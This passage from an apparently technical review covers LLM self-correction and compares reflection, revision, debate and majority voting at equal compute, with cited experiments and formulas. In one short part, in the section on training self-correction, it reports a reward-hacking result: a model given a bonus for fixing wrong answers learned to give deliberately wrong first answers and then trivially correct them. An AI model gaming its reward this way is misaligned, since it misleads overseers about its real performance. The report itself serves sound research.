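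Reflection can also do harm by raising the score of a wrong step. If that step follows a correct partial solution, the model's chance of solving the problem strictly falls. In the 20-step problem, multiplying one wrong option's odds by four would reduce the chance of success from one in 1.05 million to one in 2.6 million. Wolf and colleagues conclude that ruling steps out is more robust than reinforcing them. The arithmetic alone can't explain this, because with two options, raising one's score has the same effect as lowering the other's. Their better argument is that a model can often spot an error locally, but may have to solve the problem to confirm that a step leads to a solution. Wrongly ruling out correct steps also matters. If reflection may identify each correct step as an error up to d times, the bound grows in proportion to d.

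### Can models find their first mistake?

Wolf and colleagues tested this on arithmetic chains and linear equations. They inserted one wrong calculation into each solution, carried its consequences through the later steps, and asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small model, to find the earliest error. It named the right step in a non-trivial share of cases, and a small share of its answers pointed to later steps. This supports the assumption, but the test was fairly easy. Every other calculation was correct, so the model could find the error by checking each line separately. A model's own mistakes are likely to be harder for it to find, because it gave them enough probability to generate them.

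In longer arguments, the first visible inconsistency may come well after the error that caused it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in locating errors, since a search for the first suspicious step will then stop too late. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B had significant difficulty locating the first error in a student's math solution, even when they were given a correct one. They did markedly better when given a corrected version that kept the student's approach, which was easier to compare with the original step by step.

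The layout of the reasoning also matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, which wrote their reasoning one self-contained step at a time. When an oracle reported that the final answer was wrong, the model identified the first faulty step, and the system deleted everything from that point and sampled a new continuation. This produced a self-correction lift of 15–31% and corrected 34% more wrong solutions than the same procedure applied to the same text without step boundaries. Larger models located their errors more precisely. This resembles the procedure in the 20-step example, except that the model does not see the rejected continuation when it writes the new one, so it could repeat it. Because the oracle triggered revision only when the answer was wrong, no correct answer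 was revised.

Wolf and colleagues studied ordinary reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They cut the traces about every thousand tokens, had the model answer 100 times from each point, and measured how many answers were correct. This pass rate mostly rose in several stages in traces that ended correctly, with some reversals, but stayed low and fluctuated in failed traces. Because traces selected for success are expected to show a rise towards the end, the changes at individual self-corrections, marked by phrases such as "Wait", are more informative. Most self-corrections changed the pass rate only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal. In a separate test with explicit rounds of reflection, the pass rate on some problems rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while on others it stayed the same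 or fell. Neither test compared reflection with fresh attempts that used the same number of tokens.

Many failed traces also violated the assumption that a model does not return to a step it has already rejected:

| Model | Failed traces with such a loop, most likely token always chosen | Same, tokens sampled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% | 38% |
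| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 28% |

The larger models looped less. All three are small by the standards of late 2026, so the trend is probably a better guide to current models than the percentages.

### Repeated revision without an oracle

When no oracle protects correct answers, two rates matter. The fix rate f is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. The break rate b is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a share aₜ of answers is right after t revisions, the next share consists of the right answers that survive plus the wrong ones that the model fixes:

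aₜ₊₁ = (1 − b)·aₜ + f·(1 − aₜ)

The accuracy stops changing when the model breaks as many answers as it fixes, so that b·a = f·(1 − a). Solving for a gives the limit

a* = f / (f + b)

and subtracting a* from both sides of the recursion shows how the accuracy approaches it:

aₜ = a* + (1 − f − b)ᵗ · (a₀ − a*)

The starting accuracy a₀ affects the path but not the limit. A model that begins at 80% can therefore end up better or worse:

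| Fix rate, break rate | Start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.2, b = 0.1 | 80% | 76% | 73% | 69% | 67% |
| f = 0.2, b = 0.02 | 80% | 82% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| f = 0.2, b = 0 (oracle protects right answers) | 80% | 84% | 87% | 93% | 100% |

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this model in terms of the probability of keeping a right answer (1 − b) and the probability of correcting a wrong one (f). *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) and *MarkovScale* (2026) derive the same limit by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two states of a Markov chain.

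Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the two rates in a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, in experiments drawn from eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracies. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to values between 0% and 100%, its accuracy converged to the same final value each time. On GSM8K, the prompt "Are you sure?" made the model abandon right answers, and its accuracy fell towards a lower limit. The formula allows any limit up to 100% if the break rate is low enough, so their claim that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" goes too far. Their main experiments also used a prompt that only asked the question again, and they note that the theory does not describe how accuracy improves within a long reasoning trace.

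Whether one revision helps depends on the accuracy beforehand. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for a gain as

f > b · a / (1 − a)

For reflection to raise accuracy, the fix rate must be more than four times the break rate if the model starts at 80% accuracy, and more than 19 times if it starts at 95%. A fix rate of 0.2 and a break rate of 0.02 would therefore raise accuracy for a model that starts at 80% and lower it for one that starts at 95%.

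The rates depend on the prompt and the set of questions, and information in the context can change them substantially. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich showed Llama 3.2 a worked solution by Mistral, another model. Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of 173 right ones. In a separate experiment on 357 Python programs that had passed their tests, revision broke 28, or 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model.

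Averages can also hide differences between questions. Suppose an oracle keeps right answers from being changed, and the model fixes half of the wrong ones at a rate of 0.4 per round but can never fix the other half. The average fix rate in the first round will be 0.2, and the formula will predict that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, but a model that started at 80% would level off at 90%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct stayed nearly constant from round to round, so this effect may have been small in their tests.

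With an oracle, revision needs fewer attempts than fresh sampling only if f is greater than p, the probability that a fresh attempt at the question is right. After t revisions, a share (1 − f)ᵗ of the initially wrong answers remains uncorrected, compared with (1 − p)ᵗ after t fresh attempts. If a model ignores its earlier answer and draws again, f equals p and b equals 1 − p, so the limit is p and revision gains nothing. In the search that Wolf and colleagues describe, f rises as the model rules out more wrong steps. In the experiments of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the model saw only its latest answer, so it could not accumulate information from earlier attempts.

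### What voting converges to

A vote picks the model's most frequent answer, so as attempts increase, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) put this share at 45% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Voting over 64 attempts nearly reached that accuracy, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer among 256 attempts.

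The right answer can win a vote without an absolute majority. In the same data, the model answered only 20% of problems correctly in more than half of its attempts, so more than half of voting's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong but where its wrong answers varied. When the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer, voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models on hard science questions, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the problems.

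The number of votes needed to find the most frequent answer depends on its lead over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K votes return this answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)·e^(−Kg²/2), where A is the number of possible answers and g is the lead. With ten possible answers and a lead of 15 percentage points, about 460 votes guarantee a probability of at least 95%, although far fewer will often be enough. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed for the guarantee.

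Voting and revision therefore suit different questions. In the table, the fix rate is 0.2 and the break rate 0.1.

| Question | One attempt | Vote over many attempts | Many revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in 60% of attempts | 60% | 100% | 67% |
| Right answer in 30%, one wrong answer in 45% | 30% | 0% | 67% |

Voting is enough for the first question, but only revision can help on the second, and the model must be better at recognizing the right answer than at producing it. Voting and revision can also be combined. If f is greater than b and many independent chains of revisions run long enough, more than half will end with the right answer, so a vote over them will return it. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* emphasizes that, for hard problems, even low rates are enough, though they take longer. With f = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the share of chains with the right answer still approaches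 67%, and the gap halves about every 23 rounds.

A majority vote is therefore a harder baseline for reflection to beat than a single attempt. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measures the fix and break rates relative to the vote, counting how often a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one and how often it replaces a right one with a wrong one.

### Debate among copies of one model

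In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, and then a vote decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that under certain conditions the discussion adds nothing on average. They give each copy a weight for each possible answer. The copy chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

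Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. Each copy then reads all five answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average, three of the five are right, which makes the weights 6 and 4 and leaves the chance at 60%. The chance rises to 80% if all five are right and falls to 40% if only one is, but the average over all outcomes stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The result holds when the copies that each one reads assign, on average, the same probability to the right answer as it does, as when identical copies all read one another. Any expected gain over a single copy must then come from the vote, which could have been taken before the debate.

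The measurements largely agree. Across seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues compared a vote among five copies with three forms of debate, each run for two, three and five rounds:

| Model | One copy | Best debate average | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did slightly better on a few tests, including professional medicine with the Qwen model, but it uses more tokens than a vote among the same copies.

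The theorem leaves out the main reason to expect debate to help, which is that one copy may find a mistake in another's reasoning. In the theorem's model, the copies count one another's answers but don't evaluate the arguments. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs move towards the right answer on average if copies weight each answer by a confidence score that is higher when the answer is correct. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct little gain over voting, as the theorem would suggest, but gave the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct a persistent gain.

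Choi and colleagues also tried an oracle that stopped any copy from changing a correct answer, which sets the break rate to zero. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above a vote with no debate. When copies instead kept any answer that matched the current majority, the average reached 75.2%, below that vote.

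## Equal-budget experiments without outside help

Revision raises accuracy only if a model corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and it is worth using only if it achieves more than voting with the same number of tokens. In mathematics, merely prompting small models to criticize their own answers gives worse results than voting. Results for models trained to reason are more divided, partly because some researchers equalize the number of answers, others the number of tokens, and others only the maximum number of tokens.

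### Revision with and without an oracle

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, an oracle stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with oracle | Revised twice, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
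| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The oracle could account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. A program could cross out its last answer whenever the oracle let the revision continue, then guess among the remaining options. In two rounds, it would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5's starting accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%, which is higher than GPT-4 actually reached.

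Without the oracle, accuracy fell in all four cases. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and it changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same test. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the review request, which changed the size of the drop but never produced a gain.

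Huang and colleagues also traced one of the large gains reported for Self-Refine to a weak first prompt. The task was to write sentences containing a long list of given words, and the feedback prompt explained it more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision, compared with the 67.0 Self-Refine had reported after revision. Revising the better drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

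A model may also take a request to reconsider as a hint that its answer is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with one of five short replies. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9.

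After the plain question, the models abandoned 36% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones, so their doubts were somewhat informative. But because most first answers were right, the models still lost more right answers than they gained. The median first answer was only ten words long, so the experiment is better evidence about deference to a user than about extended reflection.

### The first comparisons with voting

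Huang and colleagues also compared debate with voting on GSM8K, allowing each method nine responses from GPT-3.5. Debate among three copies of the model reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple vote reached 88.2%. This is consistent with the theorem that discussion adds nothing on average.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to seven methods. It allowed at most 20 calls to the model or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both the text the model read and the text it wrote. Within that limit, self-consistency drew 20 attempts, debate ran six copies for three rounds, and Reflexion made ten attempts with nine reflections in between. Self-consistency matched or beat the other two on all five datasets in the main comparison, and Reflexion came last. The answers in the debates became less varied with each round, which made it harder for the copies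 to correct a shared mistake.

One method that relies on self-evaluation, Tree of Thoughts, did win. The model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues only with the promising ones. Wang and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts beat every other method by a wide margin, even after they accounted for its greater use of compute. With GPT-3.5, it fell well behind voting. The puzzle suits this approach because a model can often tell early that the remaining numbers cannot make 24, but GPT-3.5 apparently could not judge even that reliably enough.

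### Seven methods at their own measured cost

Wang and colleagues reported no margins of error and used only 100 questions per dataset, so chance could explain some of the differences they found. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with statistical tests, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, for a total of 36 comparisons.

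Mirzaei first drew 16 reasoning traces per question and used them to work out how accurate a vote would be with any number of traces up to 16. Mirzaei then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens. For example, Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism used 1,784 tokens per GSM8K question on the smallest model, enough for about six independent traces. It reached 72.0% accuracy, while a vote using that many tokens reached 78.3%.

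The table shows the difference from voting in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that was still significant after Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace, most likely tokens | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan first, then solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
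| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate, three copies | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best of eight, model judges | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method was significantly better than voting, and ten results were significantly worse. After a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only the two largest losses, 14.1 and 10.1 points, remain significant. With 150 questions, the experiment could usually detect differences of five or six points, so it does not rule out smaller benefits.

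Self-Refine lost to voting mainly because revision usually left its accuracy unchanged. In five of the six settings, it was exactly as accurate as a single trace with no revision, although it used roughly five or six times as many tokens. The revisions either left the answers alone or made as many wrong as they corrected. Voting improved accuracy with the same token budget.

Reflexion prompts the model to check whether its answer is correct and retries only if the model marks it wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, marked its own answer correct on all 300 questions, so the method stopped after one trace each time and never reflected. Reflexion seems to do better in the table, but on this model its good result came from using little compute. The 3B model marked its first answer correct on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH questions. Mirzaei therefore added a version that always retries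 three times. This version was no more accurate than a single unrevised trace in any of the six settings.

### Judging and counting the same eight answers

Best-of-N allows a more direct test, because it can compare the model's judgment with a vote over the same attempts. Mirzaei sampled eight answers per question, then either had the model read all eight and pick one or took the most frequent answer.

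| Model and test | Model picks | Most frequent answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

At 7B, neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. On MATH, the 1.5B model disagreed with the majority answer on 55 of 150 questions, and the 7B model on 24. When the 7B model and the majority disagreed and exactly one was right, the model was right a third of the time. To outperform majority voting, a model would have to be right in more than half of such cases. The counts are too small to show whether larger models would be.

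The prompt may also matter. Mirzaei asked the models to choose among all eight solutions at once, and the smallest model picked the first one listed about three quarters of the time. Scoring each solution separately would at least avoid that bias.

### How far Mirzaei's results reach

All three models are small and date from 2024. Mirzaei ran each method that involves random draws only once, so the margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. The observation that self-inspection is what loses to voting was also partly post hoc. The original plan grouped debate with Self-Refine and forced Reflexion. After correcting a scoring error in best-of-eight, Mirzaei formed a second group with best-of-eight in place of debate. In every comparison, the methods in both groups scored below voting, and the test on identical answers does not depend on the grouping.

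The limit of 1,024 tokens per call also favoured voting. It cut off some of the longer MATH solutions, and a vote can still produce an answer when a few attempts are unfinished, unlike a method that relies on one final answer. Mirzaei repeated the MATH analysis on the questions that every method had finished, and two methods became significantly better than voting. Planning first was 8.5 points better on the 3B model, and best-of-eight with a model as judge was 2.7 points better at 7B. These subsets leave out many of the harder questions, but they still make the finding that nothing beats voting less secure than it looks in the main table.

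The token count, by contrast, favored best-of-eight because it left out the eight full solutions that a judge has to read. When Mirzaei counted them, the largest loss for best-of-eight grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

### Models trained to reason

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has trained newer models to question and redo their own steps in long traces. Each independent attempt already contains reflection, so a vote over several attempts combines sampling and reflection. Equal-budget experiments on these models can show only whether another pass over earlier work helps more than another complete trace.

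Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 167 programming problems. Each model produced either up to eight fresh answers or a chain of up to eight answers, in which it read earlier answers before writing the next. The fresh answers were generally better. In mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its previous answer.

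Gu and colleagues then tested three explanations. The first was that fresh attempts did better because the final answer was chosen by a vote or, for programs, by tests. Applying the same selection to the chains narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. They also checked whether a longer prompt was the problem by putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of the programming problems with the extra code and 62.2% without it.

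The evidence was stronger for the remaining explanation, that models explore less once they have an answer in front of them. Successive answers resembled each other more than independent ones did, and models thought for much less time before writing them. On a problem whose correct answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same argument each time.

These results show why the exponential saving that Wolf and colleagues proved is hard to obtain in practice. The saving depends on learning from every earlier failure, but the models that Gu and colleagues tested did slightly worse with the full history than with the latest answer alone, because they tended to copy from the history. However, these models lacked the oracle that the proof assumes. When Gu and colleagues supplied error reports from all the tests, the chains matched fresh attempts for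 two of three models.

Gu and colleagues equalized the number of answers but not tokens. The models produced less reasoning when they revised, so the fresh attempts used more computation, which may account for part of their lead.

### When a chain beats a vote

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion at equal token limits. They tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, comparing three, six or nine independent attempts with a chain of the same number of steps, in which the model had its earlier reasoning in context. They also took a vote over the answers along the chain. The chain won 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the problems with a six-step chain and 30.0% with six independent attempts.

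The token limit may explain much of this. Each attempt or step could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is probably too few for many AIME problems. An independent attempt that reaches the limit may have no answer to add to the vote, while a chain can continue the same reasoning in its next step. A six-step chain can therefore spend up to 24,576 tokens on one solution, while six independent attempts have the same total budget but are limited to 4,096 tokens per solution.

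The gains fit this explanation. On AIME, the two Qwen3 models gained 17 to 47 points from working in sequence. On GPQA-Diamond, where solutions tend to be shorter, the median gain across the five models was 2.5 points. The Qwen3 versions in this test were trained to follow instructions, not specifically to write long reasoning traces. The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI did train to reason, gained 0 to 17 points on AIME, where each problem is worth 3.3 points.

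*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a test in which extending the chain helped less. Three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 either kept thinking after a prompt to wait and think more, or spent the same number of tokens on several parallel traces. As the budget grew, parallel traces maintained or raised accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, while prolonged thinking sometimes lowered it. The two results are compatible if extra sequential tokens help a model finish its reasoning but add little once it has finished. A fair comparison therefore requires both an equal total budget and enough tokens for each independent attempt to reach an answer.

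### Training a model to correct itself

Prompting relies on a skill that ordinary training may never have taught. In 2023, Laban and colleagues took a first step toward teaching it by training Mistral-7B, an open model, on artificial conversations in which a user challenges an answer. This reduced the loss of accuracy after such challenges by about 60%. The model learned to stand by right answers more often, but the task also requires correcting wrong ones.

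SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts and gave extra reward when the second attempt improved on the first. When only the final answer is rewarded, a model can earn the reward either by solving the problem immediately or by making a mistake and repairing it, and training mostly teaches it to solve the problem immediately.

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* that ordinary reasoning training produces little self-correction in models that read images as well as text. When they added "Wait" to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's finished answers, the model went from wrong to right in 0.3% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.2%. With "Alternatively", it corrected no answers and made 0.3% wrong. This model hardly ever changed its answers, whereas the 2023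 models changed theirs too readily.

One trial gave the model a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. After about 200 training steps, the model began giving wrong first answers even when its reasoning was correct, then making trivial corrections that earned the bonus.

Octopus, a method developed by Ding and colleagues, builds examples of correction from the model's existing attempts. The model writes eight responses to a question, each with a first answer, a marker and a second answer. Combining every first answer with every second one gives 64 pairs. The training procedure selects a balanced set of successes and failures, favoring pairs that go from wrong to right. In the first stage of training, only the second answer affects the main learning signal, so training does not reward a worse first answer. The second stage trains both answers together but leaves out first answers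 that the second one had to correct.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without the constructed pairs. The Octopus procedure reached only 67.4% without the pairs and 68.6% with randomly chosen ones, so the selection mattered more than the number of examples. On MMStar, which tests reasoning about images, second answers were more accurate than first ones. Further rounds of correction raised accuracy again, although the model had been trained on only one.

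Ding and colleagues thus show that a frozen model can improve its own finished answers if its training has prepared it to do so. But an improvement over the first answer does not establish that reflection beats sampling. Better training for correction can also make sampling more useful. In independent attempts on MMStar, the trained model's lead over the ordinary version grew from 2.5 points at pass@1 to 4.6 at pass@32.

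### Translation, database queries and open-ended writing

Voting rarely works for choosing among translations or essays, so the alternatives to reflection on those tasks are to pick a draft at random or have the model judge its own drafts.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2025) tested up to three rounds of reflection with ten models on four kinds of task. The results varied by task and model. All ten models improved in mathematics. On 100 problems from MATH-500, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 74% to 86% after one round and to 88% after three. On database queries, the same model gained about 6% in relative terms after three rounds, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 5%. In translation, Claude models generally improved, while Amazon's smaller Nova models got worse.

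The gains in mathematics contrast with the results of Huang and Mirzaei, but Butler and colleagues compared reflection with a single unrevised answer, which is easier to beat than a vote. The accuracy of Amazon's smallest model, Nova Micro, rose from 22% to 71% after one round, a jump so large that its first answers may have been unusually poor for their prompt. Butler and colleagues also compared reflection with longer thinking before the first answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 93% with a large thinking budget and no separate revision, but at a higher cost. With a small budget, it was less accurate than with one round of reflection, which took about the same time.

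In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models the open-ended task of supplying new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure whether people override a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must give the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. The models had to follow this pattern without copying existing test items.

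Eight models made 256 first attempts, and three of the same models judged that 59 met the criteria. The system told each model which of its questions had failed, and the model then wrote an analysis and tried again. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, counting questions that passed the first time. Retrying without analysis did about as well as two of the three forms of reflection. The third, in which the model explained its failure, recovered roughly one more question per session on average, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models.

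Since the models were told which questions had failed, the plain retry is a sampling baseline with an oracle. It used fewer tokens than the methods that added an analysis. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from retrying.

The models often repeated the fault they had just analysed. In 85% of failed second attempts, the new question failed for the same reason as the old one. A few faults were so common that chance alone would have produced a rate of about 75%. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying, proposed a riddle about lily pads that is already on the test, and proposed it again after reflecting. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others. These figures are approximate because human raters agreed only moderately with the automatic judges.

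### Whether the small-model results carry over

Yang and colleagues tested five lower-priced reasoning models, all current in October 2026, on 60 hard mathematics problems. Each answer could use up to 131,072 tokens, so short attempts are much less of a concern than in Sharma and Chopra's work. Two of the models also criticized and revised their answers. The table shows the number of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

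| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 ($0.051) | 31 ($0.048) |
| Two answers, vote | 47 ($0.098) | 31 ($0.091) |
| Criticism and revision | 48 ($0.096) | 30 ($0.059) |
| Three answers, model judges | 52 ($0.176) | 30 ($0.156) |

DeepSeek solved one more problem by revising its answer than by voting between two answers, at nearly equal cost. This is a weak test of voting, because two different answers always tie, and the rule then kept the first. With every method, the number of additional problems DeepSeek solved rose roughly in proportion to the extra cost. Qwen3-Next did not improve with any method.

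Revision made little difference. Across the 120 cases in the table, it corrected one wrong answer, recovered one empty answer, and made one correct answer wrong. This resembles the tiny effect of "Wait" on Qwen3-VL and differs sharply from the behaviour of GPT-3.5. Training to reason appears to have removed most of the harm from revising a finished answer and most of the opportunity for revision to help, perhaps because the model has already checked its work in the reasoning trace.

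Models' ability to judge their own answers has changed more. Yang and colleagues compared a model's own choice with a vote over the same sets of three mathematics answers, substituting an available answer whenever the judge returned nothing usable. The models' choices were correct in 186 of 292 cases, and the vote was correct in 182. The difference could easily be chance, and leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12–21%. But the result continues the trend that Mirzaei found between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it shows no sign of the large drop in accuracy that the smallest models had when they judged their own work.

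Mirzaei's warning about separate rounds of criticism therefore seems to apply to newer models in mathematics, although these rounds now probably waste tokens more than they reduce accuracy. The warning about self-judgment does not apply in the same way, and neither result measures how much reflection inside a reasoning trace helps. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 57 of the 60 problems with a single answer. Yang and colleagues did not have it revise or vote, and with only three problems left to solve, the test could hardly have shown which method was better.

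## Interrupting a reasoning trace with a doubt or a fact

Researchers can test the reflection inside a reasoning trace by stopping the trace at a chosen point, inserting a short text and letting the model continue. They sample several continuations with the inserted text and several from the same point without it, then compare how often each set reaches the right answer. Both sets start from identical reasoning, so any difference beyond chance comes from the insertion. This tests reflection more directly than comparing finished answers, which shows little about what happens inside the trace.

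Suppose a model is writing the version-number function and has just decided to compare pre-release labels as text. An experimenter could insert a bare doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", which adds no outside information. The experimenter could instead point to the faulty step, which adds some, or state the rule that labels made up only of digits count as numbers, which adds more.

### Inserting a bare doubt

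Kim and colleagues collected failed attempts at mathematics problems by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, and cut each trace 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through. From each cut they drew four continuations, either with no insertion or after one of four short phrases, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." Inserting a doubt recovered about 15% of the failed attempts. Some continuations with no insertion also succeeded, especially from early cuts, where the model might not yet have made its mistake. From the 90% cut they almost never succeeded, and the doubt had its largest advantage there. The choice of phrase made little difference.

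The two models had not been trained to reason at length, and such models rarely correct themselves unprompted. In six such models, Kim and colleagues found at most 35 successful self-corrections per 4,800 responses. Nearly all of these followed an obvious sign of trouble, such as a contradiction. Four models trained to reason corrected themselves far more often, and 22–35% of their corrections began with a doubt that followed no such sign.

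Most unprompted doubts are false alarms. GPT-5 judged a sample of 80 responses from each reasoning model, and on average 24% of these doubts fell on traces that were wrong. The share ranged from 37% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 16% for Qwen3-14B. A low share does not necessarily mean a model is bad at detecting errors. If only 10% of a model's traces are wrong, doubts placed at random would be justified 10% of the time, so a share of 16% would be better than chance.

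The recovery experiment used only failed attempts, which Kim and colleagues had identified with an answer key, so it measured how often a doubt fixes a wrong trace but not how often a false alarm spoils a right one. Revision raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, so a doubt that fixes 15% of wrong traces helps a model with 80% accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 3.75% of the right ones.

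### How a doubt can help without adding information

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model may already have an internal assessment of whether its reasoning is reliable. The model chooses each token based on the text so far, so they argue that this assessment cannot guide later steps until the model puts it into words. Once "I'm not sure this is right" is in the context, the model can respond by checking a step or trying another method.

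The unwritten assessment is better described as carrying usable information about the answer than as carrying mutual information beyond what the text provides, because the weights and the text already determine a frozen model's internal state. An inserted doubt works slightly differently, since the experimenter uses the same sentence whatever the model's internal state. It can only prompt the model to make an assessment or express one it has already made.

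They also prove that occasional doubts are enough to shrink a model's own uncertainty towards zero, whether or not its answer is right. But the proof assumes that each doubt removes at least a fixed amount of uncertainty as long as much of it remains, which is close to what the proof is meant to explain.
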